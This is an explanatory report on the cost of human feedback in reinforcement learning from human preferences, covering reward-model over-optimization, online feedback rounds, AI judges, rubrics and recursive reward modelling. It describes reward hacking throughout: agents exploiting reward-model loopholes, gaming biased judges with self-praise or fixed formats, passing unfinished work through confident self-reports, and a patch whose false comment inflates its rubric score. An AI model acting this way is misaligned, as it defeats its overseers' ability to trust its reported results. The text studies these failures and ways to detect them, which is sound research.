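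The number of comparisons needed also depends on the task. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) cites a proof that learning from preferences needs no more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning. But ordinary reinforcement learning needs a great many, so this is little help to an overseer with a small budget. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that in earlier guarantees for online methods, the number of comparisons grew exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a much worse answer almost never wins, so people's choices reveal very little about how much worse it is. The paper offers a method for which the number of comparisons grows much more slowly.

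The limit from Aouad's group also affects how long to train. With M = 5,500 comparisons and p = 1, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 9.3. Letting K rise above 9.3 cannot raise the limit further, but gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

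## How long does a reward model stay reliable once an agent is trained on it?

A reward model learns from people's judgements of an agent's behaviour, but training the agent on that reward model then changes the behaviour. Suppose the accounting company's engineers compare patches from the untrained agent, and the reward model learns to predict their choices well. After a thousand training steps, the agent writes patches unlike any the engineers saw, and nobody has checked the reward model's predictions on the new patches.

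Training also favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including patches that it overrates. If the agent submits a single patch, a random error is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. If the software keeps the highest-scoring patch out of 1,000, that patch probably owes its score partly to quality and partly to a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the effect for errors that are independent of quality, when both follow a normal distribution:

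expected true quality = score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

Here V is the variance, and the average patch has a quality and a score of zero. If the two variances are equal, a patch that scores 4 points has a quality of only 2.

Random errors of this kind waste some training, but true quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good, and training will then lengthen answers well past the point where extra length helps. Over-optimization is the stage where the predicted reward still rises while the true objective falls.

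### What happened when the feedback stopped

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their Atari comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, so an agent could maximize the predicted reward without ending the rally.

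*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. In each of nine games, agents first imitated an expert player and then trained on a reward model, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most experiments, software made the comparisons from the game's true score, so human error could not explain failures. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

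Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The agent had found loopholes in the reward model, so in these games the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

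A likely reason is that the comparisons covered the first agent's mistakes, and the second agent made different ones. When feedback continued during training, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially if some labels were wrong. But once the agent used a loophole often, the loophole appeared in the clips, and the comparisons trained the reward model to stop rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they collected no new feedback during training.

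### Measuring the turning point

To find out when over-optimization begins, researchers must track the true quality of the agent's behaviour throughout training. Measuring this accurately with human judges would take a great many comparisons, so Gao's group at OpenAI replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

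They did this in two ways, through reinforcement learning and through best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. This changes which answers come out without changing the language model.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The measure is the average of ln(p_new / p_old) from the previous section, which is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy gives answers that the original would rarely have given. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues define the distance d as the square root of the KL, and found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

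best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting policy scores 0, and one point is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Roughly, α is how quickly the true score improves at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives the following true scores.

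| Distance d | True score | Answers per prompt (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 200 billion |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 0 | 7 × 10⁴³ |

The true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and by d = 10 all the improvement is gone. In general, the peak is α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both. The last column shows that nobody could reach the peak in this example by sampling. With a worse reward model, the true score peaks earlier and lower. If β = 0.25, it peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers per prompt.

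Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its formula peaks at about 1.8 when d = 4.5 and returns to zero at d = 12.2. Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning also makes many changes unrelated to the reward. The two methods had more similar true scores when compared at the same predicted reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

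Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit is weaker evidence that they are right. But they chose the best-of-n formula with data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or d = 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right when d is very small.

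With larger reward models, the score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the peak, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

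These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its judge. They leave out any gap between the judge and what people want, such as when an agent learns to mislead the people who judge it. Gao and colleagues also warn that a more capable agent might deliberately manipulate its reward model, in which case their curves could no longer hold.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

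The same rise and fall in quality occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, which don't use one. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fit about as well as the formula, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall than for the formula's logarithmic term.

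Gao's group had not found a clean rule for the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues' limit, described in the previous section, provides one. Under that limit, going from 5,500 to 55,000 comparisons raises the useful KL only from 9.3 to 11.6, and so raises d from 3.05 to 3.41.

These numbers are a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning, because they describe a policy that changes only in ways the comparisons support. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models on at most about 4,000 comparisons. The rule gives a KL of about 9 for that many comparisons, but the true score was still improving at a KL of around 50.

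Wolf and colleagues studied the effect of collecting fresh judgments in rounds. In each of four rounds, a simulated judge compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. After one round, over-optimization was severe, and beyond a KL of about 200 the true score fell below that of the starting policy. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive even at that KL, provided each round's policy training restarted from the original model.

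The number of comparisons and how recent they were both contributed to the improvement. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better in the fourth round than in the first, although it had no more data. Training on all the comparisons so far did better still. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

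Gao and colleagues had predicted a gain from this kind of schedule. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final true score rises by β × d × ln k. In the example with β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add 2.5 points to the peak of 1.8. Each extra round adds less than the one before, which agrees in direction with Wolf's results. But in Wolf's experiments, when each round continued from the previous policy, an agent that had already over-optimized usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model, so the benefits of successive rounds do not simply add up.

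### Stopping to buy fresh feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built a training procedure around this problem. They studied work that an expert can judge well but has no time to judge often. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on a reward model until the true reward stops improving.
2. Stop and have the expert write critiques of the policy's current work.
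3. Use the critiques to update the reward model, then resume training.

In one task, the policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. In the other, the policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned the best first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both tasks, the expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. The reward model was another copy of the policy's base model, so it was much weaker than the expert.

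Ye and Benton set an upper limit by training each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured what share of this gain each cheaper method recovered.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
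| Rubric, rewritten after each stop | up to 35%, with 1/50 of the expert samples | about 35%, with 1/30 |
| Graded examples chosen for each prompt | about 35%, with about 5,000 samples | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller batches | about 80%, with as little as 1/20 | 100%, with as little as 1/10 |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, large batches | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

The rubric and example methods put the expert's guidance into the reward model's prompt. For each rubric, a strong language model read ten of the expert's critiques and wrote grading instructions based on them. The software tried 10 or 20 rubrics and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. Using a single set of graded examples for all prompts was largely ineffective, because the agent learned to exploit it even faster than it learned to exploit a rubric.

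Rubrics helped with stories, but almost all the improvement came from the first one. In later rounds the policy soon scored close to the maximum on each new rubric without pleasing the expert. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. Haiku was already a fairly good judge of these plans, so written guidance may have helped it less.

In these methods, the expert spent most of the work on grading. A rubric needed ten critiques, but choosing between rubrics took 800 graded stories or 960 graded plans, some of which the software could reuse from earlier steps. The expert also graded 100 new samples every 50 training steps to check whether the true reward had fallen. Ye and Benton thought these checks were necessary because, like Wolf's group, they found over-optimization hard to reverse.

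Fine-tuning changes the reward model's parameters so that it learns to write critiques like the expert's before giving a score. This was more robust, and the researchers could update the reward model at fixed intervals without watching for a fall. It needed a large first batch of critiques, because training on only a few made the story grader agree with the expert less than before. With 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update, the story writer recovered about 80% of the possible gain. The largest version used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more at each update.

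Ye and Benton also trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as the largest version. Over-optimization began within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. A grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. This suggests that developers should ask experts for reasons. But the score-only grader also gave its scores without writing any analysis first, so part of the difference may come from reasoning before scoring.

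How the researchers chose samples for the expert made no difference. They compared random selection with choosing the samples on which the reward model's grades varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Two rubrics written from the same samples differed more from each other than the averages for these selection methods did. The researchers tested this only for prompts, which hold five to ten critiques, so the result is weak evidence about choosing thousands of samples for fine-tuning.

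The study's expert was always a language model. A human expert would be slower and probably less consistent, and Claude Haiku may be better at imitating another Claude model than a person. Ye and Benton tested two tasks and ran each method only once or twice. A difference as large as 35% versus 80% is probably real, but the exact savings could change with another run.

### What each remedy costs

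A KL penalty, like the one in the summarization experiments, offers protection without requiring extra human judgments. In Gao's experiments, however, policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy had the same true score with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

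The main drawback of a strong penalty is lower performance, since it also discourages changes that people would like. A weak penalty may not protect the agent. Wolf and colleagues used a small penalty throughout, and the first round still collapsed. To set the penalty well, developers need to know roughly where the true score peaks, and they need human judgments to find out.

In an ensemble, several reward models score each answer, and the agent trains on their average or lowest score, in the hope that they do not all make the same mistake. Running four models takes about four times the computing and memory of running one. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that, with models of 70 million parameters, the average did not significantly improve on the latest model alone. With 160 million, ensembles improved considerably and came close to the results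 of one model trained on all the data. An ensemble may therefore be worth the extra computing when judgments cost $100 each, but it cannot correct an error that all its members learned from the same comparisons.

Online feedback has the best evidence, but it uses the most human time. If the judgments arrive late, the agent may keep training on an outdated reward model. New judgments also help only if they are right. In some of the games Ibarz tested, contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model therefore learned to reward the exploring itself, and the agent got stuck in repetitive, useless behaviour even though the feedback continued.

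### A recurring expense

A reward model usually needs new human judgments less often as training continues. Christiano's group collected comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the number of time steps completed, so each doubling of training length added the same number of comparisons. Even so, Ibarz's full schedule used 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 during training.

Later runs may not have to repeat all of this work. Ye and Benton took the story graders from successive rounds of fine-tuning and used each, without further updates, to train a new policy from scratch. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the original policy's work, did not. This result is more encouraging than those from the frozen Atari models, but it comes from one task, and the new policy started from the same model as the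 old one. There is less evidence that developers could keep a reward model and substitute a more capable agent.

Ye and Benton's smaller setting for research plans gives a rough estimate of the cost. It used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more after every 250 training steps, or 32,000 attempts by the policy. For 100,000 attempts, the accounting company would need the first batch and three updates, a total of 7,500 critiques. At half an hour each, these would cost $375,000, including $225,000 for the updates during the run. Judging every attempt would cost $5 million.

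A second run with the same reward model might need no updates, but the company would have to check. Grading 100 patches every 50 steps, as Ye and Benton did for their rubrics, would take 1,500 judgments and cost another $75,000.

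## Can AI judges replace most human judgments?

An engineer's half-hour review of a patch costs the accounting company $50. An AI judge, a language or vision model that evaluates an agent's behaviour, can assess the same patch for a few cents. The engineers describe what they want once, and the model applies their description to every attempt.

### From a written principle to a reward

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to compare answers for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model answered provocative requests, criticized its answers using a principle from the list and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that fitted a principle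 better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores to train the chatbot.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the contractors for some or all of the comparisons, and the other steps are the same as in the training of InstructGPT. The accounting company's engineers might write the instruction "choose the patch that is less likely to expose customers' bank details", and an AI judge could apply it to 5,500 pairs of patches. Comparing that many pairs would take one engineer almost three years.

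A one-sentence principle leaves much to the judge's interpretation, and the judge's choice alone does not show how it applied the principle. Many newer reward models therefore write out their reasoning before they give a score, as Ye and Benton's graders did after training on critiques. Developers can read this reasoning, but generating it takes more computing. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OSReward* that more reasoning raised the accuracy of weak judges by a few percentage points but barely improved the strongest.

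*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the criteria more specific. Each question had its own rubric, with a weight for each criterion. An AI judge checked the answer against the rubric, and its score became the reward. This allowed training on medical and scientific questions whose answers no simple program could check. Developers can use such scores to train the agent directly or to train a smaller reward model that is cheaper to run.

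### A rubric for the apostrophe bug

The engineers might write the five criteria below for the crash caused by apostrophes in customers' names. Patch A handles apostrophes correctly, but its code is cryptic. Patch B deletes every apostrophe with one clear line of code.

| Criterion | Checked by | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export no longer crashes | Program | 4 | 4 | 4 |
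| All earlier tests still pass | Program | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Customers' names stay the same | AI judge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The patch changes nothing unrelated | AI judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The next programmer can follow the code | AI judge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Dividing by the total weight gives patch A a reward of 0.9 and patch B a reward of 0.8, even though the engineers would reject patch B outright. If patch B also includes a comment that names stay the same, and the judge accepts it as true, patch B's reward rises to 1.0 and training favours it over the correct fix.

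*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes guarding against such errors by using programs to check criteria wherever possible, showing the AI judge only the evidence it needs for each criterion, and handling violations of critical rules separately. Here, a program could compare the names in the exported file with those in the database. The company could also give a reward of 0 to any patch that alters a name, whatever its other scores. The engineers would still have to think of that rule, as they would when writing a reward function by hand.

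### What a verdict costs, and how often it is right

Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges on agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. They collected 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge was given the agent's written reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots, and classified the attempt as a success or a failure.

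The researchers also selected 284 hard cases, mostly attempts that the human annotators had disagreed on. The table gives results in percent and the price of one pass over all 1,019 attempts.

| Judge | Price | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, hard cases | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $100 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
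| Gemini 3 Flash | under $3 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 86.0 | 44.4 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 57.6 |
| "Failure" every time | $0 | 57 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

About 70% of the hard cases are failures, so a program that always answers "failure" does as well on them as the best judge. The last two columns are more informative. Their average is 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, a gap of 4.5 points, compared with 13 points in raw accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper judge, differs mainly in being more lenient. It accepted about 110 of the 198 hard failures, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 60.

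Accepting a failure is especially harmful in training because it rewards the agent for failing. Suppose only 500 of the bug-fixing agent's first 10,000 patches are good. If Claude Opus 4.8 had the same error rates on patches as on all the computer tasks, it would accept about 456 good patches and 1,055 bad ones, so 70% of the rewarded patches would be bad. The agent could still learn, because a good patch would be about eight times as likely to be rewarded as a bad one. But if the accepted bad patches have something in common, such as a confident summary at the end, the agent can learn to produce that feature instead of good patches.

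Sun and colleagues calculated the price of judging a modest training run with 200 updates and 256 attempts per update. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 (or about $5,000 at $100 per pass), $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they trained. They consider the strongest judges too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training requires. That is true for many universities, but at ten cents each, verdicts on the accounting company's 100,000 patches would cost $10,000, compared with $5 million for verdicts from its engineers. These prices are from May 2026, and the models have since had successors.

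Some verdicts cost more because the judge has to look things up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B model to correct or withdraw false claims in its long answers. Checking a correction properly meant having a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, search the web. They estimated the price of doing this for the first 300 steps of training:

32,768 samples × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064

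They used probes instead, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity rather than its text. Gemini graded a set of examples, and the probes learned to predict its grades from Gemma's activity. Calculating the rewards then took 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each:

12.43 × 128 × $2.40 = $3,818

The first figure covers only search fees and assumes one search per sample, so the full price would probably be higher. It also assumes that training on Gemini's own verdicts would need the same number of samples. The second figure leaves out the price of having Gemini grade the examples for the probes. Both figures cover the cost of computing rewards, but not the rest of the training.

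Prasad and colleagues report that the finished system made 58% fewer false claims, but most of this reduction came from flagging and correcting claims as the model wrote. Without those corrections, the trained model made 10% fewer. They did not train a model on Gemini's verdicts for comparison, so their results don't show how much quality is lost by using the cheaper reward, which saves about 99%.

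In other settings, the judge adds little to the cost of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to find the steps in an attempt that made progress. Their method lists the conditions that a finished task must meet and which of them depend on others. After each attempt, the model reads the record once and marks where the agent met, broke or repaired each condition. A formula then calculates progress:

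progress = average over all conditions of (1 if met, otherwise 0) × e^(−distance to the nearest broken prerequisite)

A condition with no broken prerequisite counts in full. Suppose the bug-fixing agent must find the faulty function, prepare a test file, write a fix that depends on both, and confirm the fix. Once it has done all four, its progress is 1. Then it decides that the fault is in a different function. Finding the function now counts 0, the test file still counts 1, the fix counts 0.37, and the confirmation counts 0.14. Progress falls to 0.38, and the step that caused the fall receives a negative reward.

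On simulated household tasks, a small agent trained this way succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the same training without these rewards. The annotating model read only failed attempts, so the number of calls to it per training step fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved. Each step took 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 without the annotations, and the agent's text generation took up about 75% of the step. An annotator with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger one, worked about as well.

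Annotation was therefore not the bottleneck, but it was also easier than the judging in *OSReward*. The simulator determined whether the agent had finished the task, and the annotator only divided the credit among the steps. Chen and colleagues also wrote the rules for how conditions depend on each other, and they point out that open-ended tasks may not have such clear conditions.

### Mistakes that judges have in common

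For every judge in *OSReward*, the most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors. The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning a judge on the same evidence. An agent that reports saving a file may therefore pass without having saved it.

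The accounting company could hide the agent's explanations from the judge and show only its actions. In *OSReward*, hiding the explanations lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. It might also make the judge harder to mislead, but the small drop in overall accuracy doesn't show that it would.

Adding more judges helps little. Sun and colleagues found that a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the three tended to misjudge the same attempts. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but voting does not identify which one.

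Training can correct some of this leniency. To build OS-Shepherd, Sun and colleagues had several strong judges assess each attempt and kept only those on which almost all of them agreed. They trained small models on the resulting 96,600 examples, then on failures that looked like successes. The share of hard failures that the 9-billion-parameter model caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of hard successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. Selecting examples by agreement needs no new human labels, but it keeps any mistake that all the judges make.

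A judge can also have the same weaknesses as the agent it evaluates. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models can prefer their own text to text that people consider equally good. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma to judge a policy that had also started as Gemma. The policy made more false claims after training, which the researchers attribute to the judge being poor at telling good corrections from bad ones. When used to choose the best of 256 corrections, probes of Gemma's internal activity succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's own ratings.

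Gemini both graded the examples for the probes and measured the final improvement. If Gemini marks a false claim as true, the agent earns a reward for it in training and credit in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to look for such errors.

Judges are weaker still at grading how well an agent did a task. For successful attempts in *OSReward*, people also rated on a two-level scale how closely the agent's actions matched what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 did best, with an accuracy of 58.7% averaged across the two levels, but giving every attempt the same rating would score 50%. The accounting company would have reason to trust an AI judge less on whether "the next programmer can follow the code" than on whether the agent finished the task.

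### Agents that learn to please the judge

Random errors in an AI judge's scores largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a biased judge rewards the same feature every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect by adding known biases to a judge.

The researchers used two judges, both based on a 27-billion-parameter model. One scored each answer against a rubric, and they used this clean score as the measure of true quality. The other checked only for one planted feature and added 0.5 to the reward when it found that feature. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on the total. They tested four biases on two sets of prompts, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which it began.

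| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Warm, polite phrases | no hacking | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed three-part format | 301 | no hacking |

They considered hacking to have begun once the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. In the typical run, the total reward then kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

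The agent found a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in other answers

The ratio was about 1 for polite phrases in medical answers, which the agent had learned to exploit by step 68. For self-praise it was a little over 0.5, so good answers had only about half the odds of containing it. Training at first favoured answers without self-praise, so the agent took much longer to discover the bonus. The pattern held within each set of prompts, but with only six runs it is suggestive at best.

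The hacking made the agents worse at their tasks. On a test of medical answers, the untrained agent scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The agent trained to follow instructions with the self-praise bonus also became worse at following them, falling from 31.7 to 23.7. Arena-Hard, another AI-judged test, did not detect this loss. It is a general test in which the judge compares answers, and the agent scored slightly higher on it than the untrained agent. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge gave higher scores for the same habits.

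They also built an agent to detect hacking from the training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compared early and late answers, hypothesized what had changed, measured how often the change occurred, and narrowed down when it began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps, and cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors that examined each point in training separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test does not show how often the agent raises false alarms.

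The human validation was small, and the researchers did it themselves. Five of them labelled 120 answers for how visible the planted feature was, without knowing which stage of training each came from. All five agreed on 71%. Two of them also scored answers from 24 training steps against the rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports using the clean score as a reference, but outside reviewers might have noticed faults that the researchers and their judge both missed.

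Real AI judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance what they are. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined ordinary judges on medical and scientific questions. Agents trained with weak judges earned higher scores from those judges, but their scores from a panel of stronger models did not rise to match. Training with a stronger judge greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

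A good judge also cannot make up for a poor rubric. Even with stronger judges, training made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and it lowered their overall quality as judged by the panel without the rubric. Most rubrics reward an answer for what it includes, so an agent can raise its score by adding more content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests adding criteria that penalize specific faults, changing the weights, or updating the rubric during training. Its panel also consisted of AI models, so it may miss some of the same faults as the judges, even though the researchers calibrated it against experts.

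### The work left for people

People still have to write the criteria, supply reference judgments to test the judge, and audit samples of its verdicts. For the accounting company's 100,000 patches, the bill might look like this:

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rubrics | 100 bugs, one hour each | $10,000 |
| Reference judgments | 500 patches, half an hour each | $25,000 |
| Audits during training | 1,000 patches, half an hour each | $50,000 |
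| AI verdicts | 100,000 at ten cents | $10,000 |
| Total | | $95,000 |

These amounts are assumptions, but they show how the costs change. The total is less than 2% of the $5 million for reviewing every patch, and almost 90% of that total pays for human work. Ten times as many attempts at the same bugs would add $90,000 in AI verdicts but nothing for rubrics and reference judgments. The best argument that AI judges remove the human bottleneck is that human work no longer has to grow with the number of attempts.

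The opposing argument is that AI judges only hide the bottleneck. A company that skips the audits sees the reward rise but can't easily tell whether the patches are improving. *OSReward* could measure how lenient its judges were because people had spent roughly 800 hours labelling and checking attempts, about 47 minutes for each one in the final set. The human work is now small enough to cut without any immediate effect on training, so a company in a hurry may well cut it.

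For work that people can judge, the evidence favours using AI judges for most verdicts and paying people to audit them regularly. The audits should focus on highly rewarded patches and compare early ones with late ones, because that is where exploited biases become visible. If engineers check 200 accepted patches at each of five points in training, they can estimate a 10% rate of wrong acceptances to within about 4 percentage points, which is accurate enough to notice a rise to 30%.

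Audits of this size are much less useful for finding rare faults. If one accepted patch in 1,000 opens a security hole, a random sample of 1,000 patches has a 37% chance of including none of the faulty ones. A larger sample would improve the odds of catching one, but only if the engineers can recognize the hole.

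## What if the work is too hard or too long for a person to judge?

Some work is too hard for the engineers to judge, such as the encryption code, and some is too long, such as a redesign of the whole accounting program that would take an engineer a month to review. Several proposals try to improve people's judgments of such work with help from an AI system.

### Agents that help people judge other agents

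Leike and colleagues call their proposal recursive reward modelling. It trains a series of agents, each of which helps people judge the next:

1. People train agent A₁ by ordinary reward modelling, on a narrow job they can judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps people judge the work of A₂, which has a harder job and trains by reward modelling on these assisted judgments.
3. A₂ helps people judge A₃, and so on until the last agent does the work that people wanted in the first place.

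The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel would require someone to read the whole book. If that takes ten hours, comparing 5,500 pairs of novels would take one reader 55 working years. The scheme would instead train helpers to summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each helper deals with one aspect of the book and writes far less than the novel-writing agent. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can judge how well a helper does them. The reader then scores the novel using the helpers' reports.

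The same approach could apply to work that is hard to judge for other reasons. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, which is very technical, and releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take a long time to appear. They compare the scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below them. As the series grows, people do a smaller share of the judging and rely more on the helpers.

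### Is judging easier than doing?

The scheme works only if each helper's job is easier than the job it helps to judge, so it relies on the assumption that judging work is often easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 50 customers exactly once each and return to the start, using only certain roads. With known methods, the time needed to find such a route can grow exponentially with the number of customers. Checking a proposed route only requires following it and ticking off the names. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P for those it can also solve quickly. Most believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

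In logical notation, ordinary reward modelling resembles

∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x that passes the check φ". The agent proposes x, such as a route or a patch, and the person carries out the check.

Security needs a longer formula, because a patch is safe only if every possible attack on it fails:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

This means "there is a patch x such that, for every attack y, x withstands y". The engineer cannot try every attack, but she can run one she is given. So A₂ writes the patch, A₁ looks for the attack most likely to break it, and the engineer checks whether that attack works. Each further agent in the series adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of these alternations, and Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks.

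In the theory, φ is a fixed procedure that runs quickly and never makes a mistake. A person judging a novel has no such procedure and may be tired, rushed or open to persuasion, so the analogy does not show that people can do the checking. The second formula also depends on A₁ finding a successful attack whenever one exists. If A₁ misses it, the engineer sees a failed attack and approves an unsafe patch. Complexity theory gives reason to think that checking a solution is much easier than finding one for some problems, but we can only learn by experiment whether a given job is one of them.

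### Answers that look right for ten minutes

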